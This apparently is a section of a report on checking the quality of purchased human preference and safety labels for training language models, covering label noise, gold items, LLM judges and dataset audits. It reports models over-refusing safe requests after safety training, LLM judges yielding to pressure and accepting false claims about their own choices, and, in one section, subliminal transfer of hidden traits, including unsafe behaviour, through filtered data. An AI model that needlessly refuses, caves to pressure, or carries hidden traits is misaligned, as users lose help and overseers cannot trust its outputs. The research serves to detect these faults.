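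People can agree much more often on whether an answer is harmful. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested chatbots in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and annotators disagreed about harmful content in 2.5–4.7% of cases, depending on the language. They agreed perfectly on whether a model had refused to answer, but their judgments were not independent because they were only verifying refusals that software had already flagged.

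### Noise or a difference in values

Developers that take majority votes or filter out disagreement treat disagreement as noise. Voting brought OpenAI's raters into closer agreement with its researchers. But Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve the reward model, and that leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. Those labels were less useful than confident ones but still contained information.

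*Diverging Preferences* argues that most disagreement reflects differences in what people want. The researchers read pairs on which raters had disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded the likely causes, often more than one for each pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For instance, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Format contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22%.

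These findings are good evidence that the answers differed in ways people could reasonably care about, but weaker evidence that raters chose for those reasons, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text. The researchers agreed moderately with one another on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6. They also found errors or invented facts in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, so a buyer that treated every disagreement as a matter of taste would miss many real defects.

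The wording of the task can cause disagreement too. In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Some of the disagreement probably came from raters who saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently, which the developer can settle by deciding how much each should count.

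When raters disagree on a safety label, those in the minority may belong to a particular group. *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier research showing that judgments of offensive language vary with a person's background and identity. This can be hard to study. Of the 324 workers who produced Anthropic's red-teaming data, only 115 answered a demographic survey, and 94 of those were white, 10 were Black and 1 was Hispanic or Latino. Anthropic had collected the data anonymously, so it could not examine whether workers from different groups attacked the model differently.

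The overall agreement rate doesn't show whether raters disagree because a group holds a different view or because raters were careless. If a tenth of raters find a certain kind of joke harmful and the rest find it harmless, two raters chosen at random would agree 82% of the time. They would also agree 82% of the time if everyone found the jokes harmless but clicked the wrong button on one in ten. Majority voting would correct the wrong clicks, but it would also discard the minority's view when some raters do find the jokes harmful.

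Developers can tell these cases apart by giving the same people similar items more than once. Raters who object to the jokes will keep objecting, while wrong clicks will be scattered across people and items. Repetition also identifies raters who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic study of public opinion in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Adding more raters like these to each item would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect a real preference.

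Researchers' answers are also less authoritative when the disagreement is about values. Stiennon and colleagues write that treating researchers' labels as the gold standard is probably inappropriate for such tasks, and they recommend hiring raters from the groups the technology will affect.

### Biases that researchers and raters share

Two different levels of accuracy can produce the same agreement rate. Two judges agree 73% of the time if each is right 84% of the time, but also if each is right only 16% of the time. Raters are unlikely to be that inaccurate across a whole dataset, but they could be on a particular kind of item.

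For example, suppose a user asks for comments on a weak short story. One answer praises the story warmly, and the other politely explains that the ending makes no sense. If researchers and raters each independently choose the praise in 90% of such comparisons, they will agree on 82% of them, even if the guidelines call for honest criticism. Training raters to match the researchers more closely would strengthen the bias.

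OpenAI's researchers noticed that their raters preferred copied sentences because the researchers themselves wanted something else. A researcher in a hurry is less likely to notice a mistake that takes effort to check. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A researcher who compared the same answers without clicking the links could easily have agreed with the raters.

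Length is harder to judge because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluations that control for length, and fact-checking to catch answers that are fluent but wrong. Stiennon and colleagues ran a test close to a length-controlled evaluation. They asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then had other people choose between the original and the edited version. These people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% when the edit shortened the summary. For the larger reward model, the figures were 82.8% and 62.6%.

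The shorter versions may have been smaller improvements, which would explain part of both drops. But the reward model's preference fell by about 20 points and the people's by about 8, so the model was much more biased towards length than they were. A buyer that looked only at overall agreement would have seen a 1.3-point difference between the model and the people.

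## Experiments in which the errors are known in advance

Nobody knows exactly how many labels in a purchased batch are wrong, so agreement rates can't show how much harm the errors do or how many of them a check misses. Experimenters avoid this problem by creating the errors themselves. They reverse a known share of labels and observe the effect on training, or plant items with known answers and see who gets them right.

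### Random errors in training

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a large reward model on real preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model then wrote pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot answers. They labelled each pair using the large model's scores, but made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model, and measured how often its new outputs beat its old ones.

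When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of labels were wrong, but made the model worse at 50%.

Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose a share q of labels favours answer A, and someone reverses each label with probability p. The new share is

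p + (1 − 2p) · q

If each label is flipped at random with probability p, and p is below 50%, the majority answer stays the same but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2p. For close comparisons, the number of labels needed to find the better answer grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)².

| Labels reversed | A 90% majority becomes | Labels needed on close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times as many |
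| 30% | 66% | 6 times |
| 40% | 58% | 25 times |
| 45% | 54% | 100 times |

A developer can tolerate many random errors only if it has plenty of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend with 33.6% of its 300,000 labels wrong as it did without noise, but suggests that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears clearly.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. The table shows the range of accuracy the models kept, as a share of their best accuracy.

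| Dataset | Who made the labels | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Paid raters | 79–93% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safety | Paid raters | 85–94% |
| LMSYS | Users of a public chatbot site | 92–95% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 93–95% |

Shen and colleagues call these datasets extremely tolerant of noise, but the percentages understate the damage. A model that guesses scores 50%. If a reward model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 90% of it would leave 63%, a loss of 7 of the 20 points above chance. Accuracy also counts only which answer scored higher, not by how much. As the researchers reversed more labels, the models' predictions moved towards 50%, often without changing which answer scored higher.

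Accuracy can barely fall when a smaller share of labels is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on Anthropic's data. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, although predictions flipped on 11% of pairs. Some predictions might also have differed between two models trained on clean labels. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one.

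A smaller gap does no harm by itself if the better answer still scores higher. Wu therefore had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The picks got worse as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. Yet even at 50%, the reward model's own score for its pick rose steadily with more answers to choose from. This would happen with any scorer, since the highest of 64 scores is usually above the highest of 8, so a developer can't take rising reward scores as a sign that the labels were good.

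The UltraFeedback dataset contained real errors that training didn't expose. According to Wu, a bug had distorted its scores, and the corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release.

The experiments give different results for how much error is tolerable, partly because they count errors differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones instead of reversing them. The reward model's score on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. A random label favours the right answer about half the time, so randomising half the labels is closer to reversing a quarter of them.

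The results also depend on how many errors the data contained at the start. Gao and colleagues began with labels that were correct by definition, whereas Wu, like Shen and colleagues, reversed labels in data that already contained errors. If 25% of a dataset's labels are wrong, reversing a random 30% of all its labels raises the share to 40%, within the range where Gao and colleagues found steep losses. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's data had more errors to begin with, because predictions from models trained on it moved towards 50% especially quickly.

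### Errors that point the same way

Random errors do limited damage because most labels on each kind of comparison are still right. When raters share a habit, most labels on one kind of comparison can be wrong. Suppose a batch has 1,000 comparisons, and 100 of them pair a long, wrong answer with a short, correct one. The table compares 100 random errors with 100 errors by raters who always choose the long answer.

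| | Random errors | Always choosing the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on the 900 ordinary pairs | 810 | 900 |
| Correct labels on the 100 pairs with a long, wrong answer | 90 | 0 |
| Pairs on which a model that learns the majority view would be wrong | 0 | 100 |
| That model's agreement with the raters' labels | 90% | 100% |

Both batches have 10% errors, but the model learns a bad rule only from the second, and buying more labels from the same raters would strengthen that rule.

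Wu tested a form of concentrated error by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in one run and the 30% with the smallest difference in another. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. This is surprising because a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger loss in training and should change the scores more.

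Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between errors spread evenly and errors concentrated on close pairs. This may be because close pairs in their data had at most about an even chance of a wrong label, while Wu reversed every close pair and left no correct ones to balance them. Purchased data probably falls between the two. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that real errors typically depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

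Even random errors can bias a model. In Wu's smaller reward model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, though Wu used different measures of correlation for the two figures. The reversed labels did not favour long answers, and the model apparently relied on length because it had little else to learn from.

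### Gold items and raters who recognise them

Gold items can catch careless raters during the work, but only if raters can't recognise them. Suppose every item has two options, and a rater recognises 80% of the gold items, gets 95% of those right, and guesses on everything else. This rater will score 86% on the gold items and 50% on the real work.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* compared recognisable gold items with hidden ones, using safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Ninety people recruited online each chose the safer of two answers to nine prompts. Two of the nine were gold items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold items looked like all the others. For the other 45, an added sentence in each gold item identified it as an attention check and gave the answer to pick.

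| Gold items | Accuracy on other items: passed both | Accuracy on other items: failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Recognisable | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden items separated careful raters from careless ones better, as the researchers expected. But each person answered only seven other questions, so the 4-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. The other questions also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether gold items predict care on close comparisons.

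Two gold items are too few to judge a rater. A rater who guesses gets both right 25% of the time, and a rater who is right 92% of the time misses at least one about 15% of the time. With ten items and a pass mark of eight, the guesser passes 5% of the time and the accurate rater fails 4% of the time. The paper recommends a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

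It also recommends choosing items that have near-certain answers and the same format as the rest. The researchers found candidates by keeping the comparisons on which a reward model had the highest confidence. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence. This method is cheap, but it selects easy items and may include some that the reward model gets wrong with high confidence, so the buyer's staff should check the selected items.

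Another difficulty is that raters who know their pay depends on their gold score may do just enough work to pass. By the paper's calculation, quadrupling the number of gold items for such raters cuts the variance of the pass-or-fail result by only slightly more than half. If raters didn't adjust their effort, the variance would shrink exponentially as gold items were added.

### Repeated items and expert checks

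A buyer can also check raters without an answer key by giving them some items twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this method with expert review. In their model, a rater judges a share η of items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The two checks then produce these agreement rates:

agreement with an expert = (1 + c · η) / 2

agreement with the rater's own earlier label = (1 + (1 − δ) · η) / 2

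Here c measures agreement between careful raters and experts, where 0 means they agree only as often as chance and 1 means they always agree. δ is how often a careful rater, when choosing a second time, effectively makes a fresh guess. Expert checks are inefficient for preferences because c is low. If a careful rater and an expert make the same choice 73% of the time, as OpenAI's researchers did with one another on summaries, c is only 0.46.

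The table applies the formulas to a buyer who wants to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful on 80% of items, and accepts about a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who agrees with careful raters 73% of the time | 73% | 68% | About 1,060 |
| Repeated items, if careful raters repeat 95% of choices | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
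| Repeated items, if careful raters repeat 80% of choices | 80% | 74% | About 530 |

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with real preference data. They estimate that even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 items per rater on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, an expert could have to redo up to half of them. A fourth dataset, with clearer preferences, would need far fewer. These figures come from calculations, not a trial with working raters, and the advantage of repetition depends on how consistent careful raters are.

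Showing a rater the same pair of answers twice can't reveal a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer answer, and it can't expose an unreliable rater who remembers the first choice and repeats it. The buyer can catch a rater who always picks the left-hand answer by swapping the order the second time.

Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it appears. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain each choice. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

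The explanations for unnoticed swaps were about as long as those for choices participants had actually made, and took about as much time to write. If a software fault recorded the wrong choice, raters asked to justify that choice might therefore not correct the error. A thoughtful explanation is also weak evidence that the label reflects what the rater thought when choosing.

### Automatic error detection

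Software can look for wrong labels by comparing each label with a model's prediction. Suppose a reward model picks the right answer 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. In a batch of 1,000 labels with 100 errors, a buyer who flags every label that differs from the model's prediction would catch 80 errors but also flag 180 correct labels. Deleting the flagged labels would leave 740 and cut the error rate from 10% to 2.7%.

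The result could be much worse if the model and the raters make the same mistakes. A detector trained on labels from raters who favour long answers would flag the few raters who chose a short, correct answer, and deleting their labels would strengthen the bias.

Gao and colleagues tested a related filter, which ignores the label and keeps only pairs with a large predicted difference between the answers. The filter did not help when errors were spread evenly across the data, because clear pairs were mislabeled as often as close ones. When errors fell mainly on close pairs, training on the filtered data gave consistently better results, even though the filter removed more than half of the pairs. A very strict filter hurt performance because too little data remained. The filter also used the same large model that had defined the correct labels, an advantage no buyer would have.

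*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method that estimates the chance that each preference label is reversed. The researchers introduced errors with a probability that varied by item, and the method's estimates closely matched the true rates. Ordinary DPO was among the methods most sensitive to these errors, and its accuracy dropped rapidly as they increased. A detector may do less well on purchased data, where errors can follow patterns its designers didn't anticipate.

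### Language models as reviewers

Meta has tested language models as assistants and reviewers for professional data labelers. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies, none on preference or safety data.

In the first experiment, 46 people employed by vendors classified comments on social media posts, half of them with suggestions from a model. The suggestions reduced the time per item by 12% and raised overall accuracy from 96.3% to 96.5%, measured against auditors' labels. Despite the high accuracy, raters missed many cases in rare categories. For example, with or without help, they were right 99.2% of the time about whether a comment was funny, but found only 20% of the funny ones.

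The second study suggests that help from a model can add errors. Two groups of ten raters answered 714 questions about images. One group was given a draft from a model and told not to copy it. This group's answers were 39% longer and took 23% more time. Auditors rated the assisted answers slightly more helpful overall and about equal to the unassisted ones on honesty, which measured accuracy. On questions about understanding a scene, however, they rated the unassisted answer more honest 47% of the time and the assisted answer more honest 13% of the time. The assisted raters had included details that the model made up.

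The third study is closest to an acceptance test. A Llama 3 model graded 397 of the raters' answers on four criteria, and 17 researchers reviewed the grades. The researchers agreed with the model on all four criteria for 79.55% of answers. That figure probably overstates independent agreement, because the researchers saw the model's grades before deciding whether they agreed.

The model's agreement with the researchers is also less impressive because most answers were good. For comprehensiveness, the model matched the researchers 83% of the time, but marking every answer "good" would have matched them 81% of the time. On the other three criteria, marking every answer "good" would have averaged 93% agreement, slightly better than the model's 91%.

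Wang and colleagues do not report what share of insufficiently comprehensive answers the model caught, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The researchers graded 18.8% of answers below "good" for comprehensiveness, and the model graded 10.2% below "good". Given how often they agreed, the model must have caught between 32% and 54% of the answers that the researchers graded below "good", and wrongly marked down at most 5% of the rest. A buyer could use such a model to choose answers for human inspection, but shouldn't assume that the answers it passes are sound.

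The alternative annotator test addresses a different decision, whether a model can replace a human rater. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask at least three people to label 50 to 100 items. They set aside one person at a time and compare how well that person and the model match the remaining people on each item. A statistical test shows whether the model does at least as well as the person, after a small allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the people.

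The researchers tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, which covered a wide range of language tasks and two tasks that combined language with images. At least one combination of model and prompting method passed on nine of the datasets. Trying 24 combinations makes it more likely that at least one will pass, so a buyer should apply the test to the particular model and instructions it plans to use.

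Passing the test also doesn't show that the model can find errors. Suppose two raters mark an answer safe and a third notices that it contains dangerous advice. If the model marks the answer safe, it agrees with the first two raters more than the third does, so it wins the comparison. Calderon and colleagues suggest variations of the test for rare labels and for tasks where minority opinions matter, and safety data would often need both.

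Asking a model to confirm its earlier judgment adds little assurance. Wu had 15 models choose between answers from Anthropic's data, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu stated the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, most gave in, and the median rate across 13 models was 91%. Asking a separate model, without hinting at the expected answer, would avoid this particular problem.

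### Traits that inspection may not reveal

All of these checks look for something wrong in a label or an answer. Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that a perfectly good answer can also pass on traits of the model that wrote it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
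2. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

The original experiments found the effect only when the teacher and student began as the same model. A likely explanation is that training a student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If both models started with the same weights, the student can also pick up traits unrelated to numbers.

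Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile in open models. In one test, they trained a student on number lists from a teacher that favored wolves. The share of the student's answers naming a wolf rose from 9% to as much as 50% when they used its standard opening instruction in both training and testing, but to only 13% when they left the instruction out of testing. With a different instruction in both stages, the share rose as high as 98%. The effect disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and needs less computing power.

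Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they updated all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between different models. The table shows how many training runs produced a stronger preference than every comparison run without the trait, and how much the preference rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison run | Median rise |
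|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by contrast, found no transfer of animal preferences between larger OLMo and Qwen models. It counted the students' answers, while Tang and colleagues measured small changes in the probability of a word, which could reveal effects that counting answers would miss. On present evidence, a buyer has much more reason to worry about text from a model closely related to the one it is training than about text from an unrelated model.

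The effect also occurs with prose and with unsafe behaviour. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a model with a favourite animal passed on that preference to models trained on its accurate paraphrases, even when the text contradicted it. For *Mechanist* (2026), researchers collected answers about laboratory work from an unsafe model, kept only the safe ones, and trained another model on them. The training raised that model's rate of unsafe responses to laboratory safety questions from 20.3% to 48.6%. The rate was 18.3% for a model trained on safe answers from an ordinary teacher, so the subject matter alone can't explain the increase.

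These results matter to a buyer if raters secretly use chatbots to write demonstrations. Suppose a developer wants human-written answers because its public chatbot flatters users too much, and some raters copy their answers from that chatbot. Even if inspectors removed every flattering answer, the next model could still pick up some of the tendency from the remaining text. The risk would probably be highest if the chatbot and the next model started from the same weights, and much lower if the raters used a rival's chatbot.

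It would also depend on how many raters did this and how strong the trait was. The standard experiments train a student model entirely on one teacher's output, and the teacher usually has a deliberately exaggerated preference. A purchased dataset would mix human writing with text from several chatbots, which should weaken any single trait.

Preference labels might carry traits too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a judge model with a favourite animal to score invented syllables or numbers written by a student model. Training on the scores moved the student's preference towards that animal. The paper detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but came from a different model, so the relationship between the models also seems to matter here.

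Deliberate tampering can be similarly hard to find by sampling, because a small share of altered items can matter.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent subliminal transfer without reducing performance on the intended task. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording where data came from and testing the model that produced it for undesirable traits. Both suggestions require the buyer to know that a model wrote the data. If a rater has hidden their use of a model, the buyer must first find out who or what wrote the answers.

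## What later audits and raters' own accounts show was missed

Several preference and safety datasets are public, so outsiders can look for faults that the original checks missed. The main audits cover data that Anthropic and Peking University collected in 2022 and 2023. These audits found some wrong labels, but the largest faults are ones an inspector could miss even after confirming every label.

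### Relabelling data already in use

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) re-examined the part of Anthropic's 2022 data meant to teach harmlessness. By then more than 1,000 papers had cited the dataset, and people had trained more than 200 models on it. Anthropic's raters had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, then compared two replies and marked the more harmful one. The audit team read a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations raters had preferred and sorted that sample into three groups.

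| Group | Share | What the preferred reply did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Failed to answer, for example by printing symbols or repeating the question |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Gave the user what they wanted, or expressed harmful views about a minority |

Most of these labels probably followed Anthropic's instructions. When someone asked for a list of perverse words, the preferred reply was the placeholder "<one of the words from the list>". A rater who chose that over a real list did what Anthropic had asked. A buyer who checked only whether raters had picked the less harmful reply could therefore have approved the whole batch. To find the fault, the buyer also had to check whether the preferred reply was good enough to train a model on. The buyer could also have let raters reject both replies.

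The audit's own labels were only moderately reliable. The team labelled 400 conversations a second time and got a kappa of 0.50, which implies the two labels matched about 70% of the time. The totals were nearly the same, with 184 unhelpful replies in one set and 183 in the other. (The second set's counts add up to 413 rather than 400, so at least one count is slightly off.) The overall percentages are therefore more trustworthy than the individual labels, so the team could estimate how much of the data was poor, but its members would have disagreed about which conversations to remove.

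Chehbouni and colleagues also found a fault that can't be seen in any single conversation. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, while "American" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data. The team trained three older models on the dataset and found that the training could make them more needlessly cautious about some demographic groups than about others.

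Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers in two datasets. It classified 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in Anthropic's data as safe. They describe the PKU-SafeRLHF safety labels as "effectively inverted".

That overstates the problem. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two answers, and both can be harmful. About 73% of Anthropic's full dataset concerns helpfulness, where raters might reject a safe recipe because it is dull. The percentages also depend on the judgment of one model, GPT-4o-mini. Human raters marked about 55% of the answers in BeaverTails, a closely related dataset, as unsafe, so GPT-4o-mini may have been stricter than people or may have judged worse answers. But a developer that took "chosen" to mean "safe" would still have trained its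 model to give harmful answers.

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for individual mistakes with software that flags a label when texts with similar meanings have different labels. The software flagged 7.0% of labels in BeaverTails, 4.5% in SafeRLHF, 12.4% in Anthropic's red-teaming data and 15.1% in its harmlessness data.

Some of the flagged labels were clearly wrong. In BeaverTails, a rater marked "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books" as unsafe. An error rate of 7% would still have met the Peking University researchers' 90% agreement threshold. The figure for Anthropic's harmlessness data is much less informative, because Zhu and colleagues split each comparison into one "harmless" and one "harmful" conversation, even when both were harmful. They attribute the data's low initial quality mainly to this step.

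Zhu and colleagues tested a program that flags likely labelling errors on Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Staff rechecked 1,000 flagged labels and 1,000 unflagged ones, and found 415 errors in the first group and 189 in the second. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the program detects 69% of errors, but that figure applies only to a sample in which half the labels were flagged. In the full dataset, the program flagged 4.8% of labels. At the same error rates, every 100 labels would include about 20 errors, and the program would catch two of them. Many of these "errors" may be disagreements over the threshold for toxicity, since the study counted a comment as toxic if 30% of the original raters had done so.

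*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used an automatic method to estimate which labels in Anthropic's data had pushed a reward model towards long answers or towards flattery. People then relabelled the 100 most suspicious pairs for each bias without seeing the original choice. In the pairs flagged for length, the chosen answer often contained factual errors, and the rejected answer was more accurate. This is good evidence that some raters made the kind of systematic error that agreement measures miss. Because the researchers picked the most suspicious pairs, it doesn't show how common the error was.

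### A fault that OpenAI found after training

OpenAI discovered a serious gap in its safety data only after training a model on it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters who knew the company's policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months. They collected four answers to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. The first model that OpenAI trained on these ratings got a perfect score for safety but refused every safe request in the evaluation.

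The raters did not collect enough examples of bad refusals. OpenAI told them to gather varied answers, but did not say how often a safe request should include a refusal as an example of a bad answer. Only a third of the safe requests had one, and the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

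Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of a sample of labels as part of collecting good human data. Such audits can reveal wrong scores and unclear instructions, but every score in this dataset could have been right. The fault was that some answers were missing, which an auditor could have found by counting the safe requests that had a low-scoring refusal.

OpenAI repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to every safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained on the repaired data gave no unsafe answers in a human evaluation, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. A model trained without any safety data gave unsafe answers about 6% of the time and refused about 2% of safe requests. A developer that tests a batch by training a model on it therefore needs to test for needless refusals as well as harm, because a model that refused everything would look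 best on a safety test alone.

In one of OpenAI's experiments, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Inspectors in the United States could easily have approved those labels, because the number was correct and the reply was kind. Mu and colleagues, who reported this, were promoting a method that uses fewer human labels, so they had a reason to emphasize problems with human data. But they were describing faults in their own company's work, and they explain in detail what went wrong.

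### A style that no guideline forbids

Raters may also pass their writing style on to models. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, investigated whether Meta's Llama models had picked up features of Nigerian English. Meta very probably used Scale AI, which closed its Remotasks labelling platform to workers in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Nigerian raters therefore probably helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1.

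Chooi gave the same prompts to each model before and after its training as an assistant. He counted pairs of neighbouring words in the answers and compared them with samples of Nigerian and American English. The distance between two sets of counts is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the sets have no word pairs in common. For each version of a model, he calculated

gap = distance from American English − distance from Nigerian English

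A rise in the gap after training means the model moved towards Nigerian English. The gap was similar for both models before training, then rose for Llama 2 and fell by a smaller amount for Llama 3.1. Llama 2 favoured "it is" and "is not", while Llama 3.1 used more contractions such as "it's". Chooi points out that Nigerian English tends to be formal.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because it rests on two models and Chooi inferred the raters' nationality from the timing. The two samples of English may differ in subject as well as dialect, and Meta may have changed other parts of the training. Meta also tested raters on grammar and writing style and had managers edit their answers, which could have made Llama 2 more formal. Counts of the word "delve", which some people attribute to Nigerian raters, are inconclusive. It appeared 7 times in Llama 2's answers and 12 times in a similar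 amount of text from Llama 3.1.

If the effect is real, ordinary inspection would not have caught it, because "it is" is correct English. To catch it, a buyer would have to compare word frequencies across a whole delivery with those in its intended users' writing, then decide whether the difference mattered.

### Work written by chatbots

Chooi warns that AI-text detectors may wrongly flag writing by people whose English resembles that of the raters who trained the models. Human reviewers could make the same mistake, and some now have to decide whether other raters' work is genuine.

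Cox (2026) reported on these reviewers in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September. He obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which can include more than 10,000 people. According to one document, reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". They also may not use AI for their own work, including Grammarly and translation tools. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and typical signs of AI use include repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell raters why they suspect them, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

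It is sensible to judge raters by the pattern across their answers. Suppose 1,000 of a project's 10,000 raters write everything with a chatbot, and a reviewer recognises 80% of AI-written answers but wrongly suspects 5% of human ones. If the reviewer judges one answer from each person, they will accuse 800 chatbot users and 450 honest raters. If they read ten answers from each person and act only when at least three look suspicious, they will accuse nearly all the chatbot users and about 100 honest raters.

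The benefit is smaller if the reviewer's mistakes depend on the rater. An honest rater who writes formally could look suspicious in all ten answers. A rater who uses a chatbot for only one answer in five would go undetected about two-thirds of the time.

Reviewers also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. According to one contractor, people often post examples in a Slack channel and ask whether AI wrote them, and "usually the answer is yes". But the people who reply don't know who wrote the text. A buyer could measure reviewers' accuracy by including some answers that staff had watched a person write and some that staff had generated with a chatbot.

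Most of these signs appear only in written work. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice leaves no prose to examine. Such raters could even score better on agreement checks, because several who consulted the same chatbot would give unusually consistent labels. For written answers, quality checks don't remove the risk of subliminal learning.

Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Investing in such tools doesn't necessarily contradict the advice against detectors, because a vendor can also detect misuse by monitoring how people work.

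Cox's evidence shows that some raters used chatbots and that some lost work for it. One contractor admitted using one and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The evidence can't show how common the practice is. Another contractor said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught", but one person sees only part of a large project, and people who speak to a reporter may not be typical.

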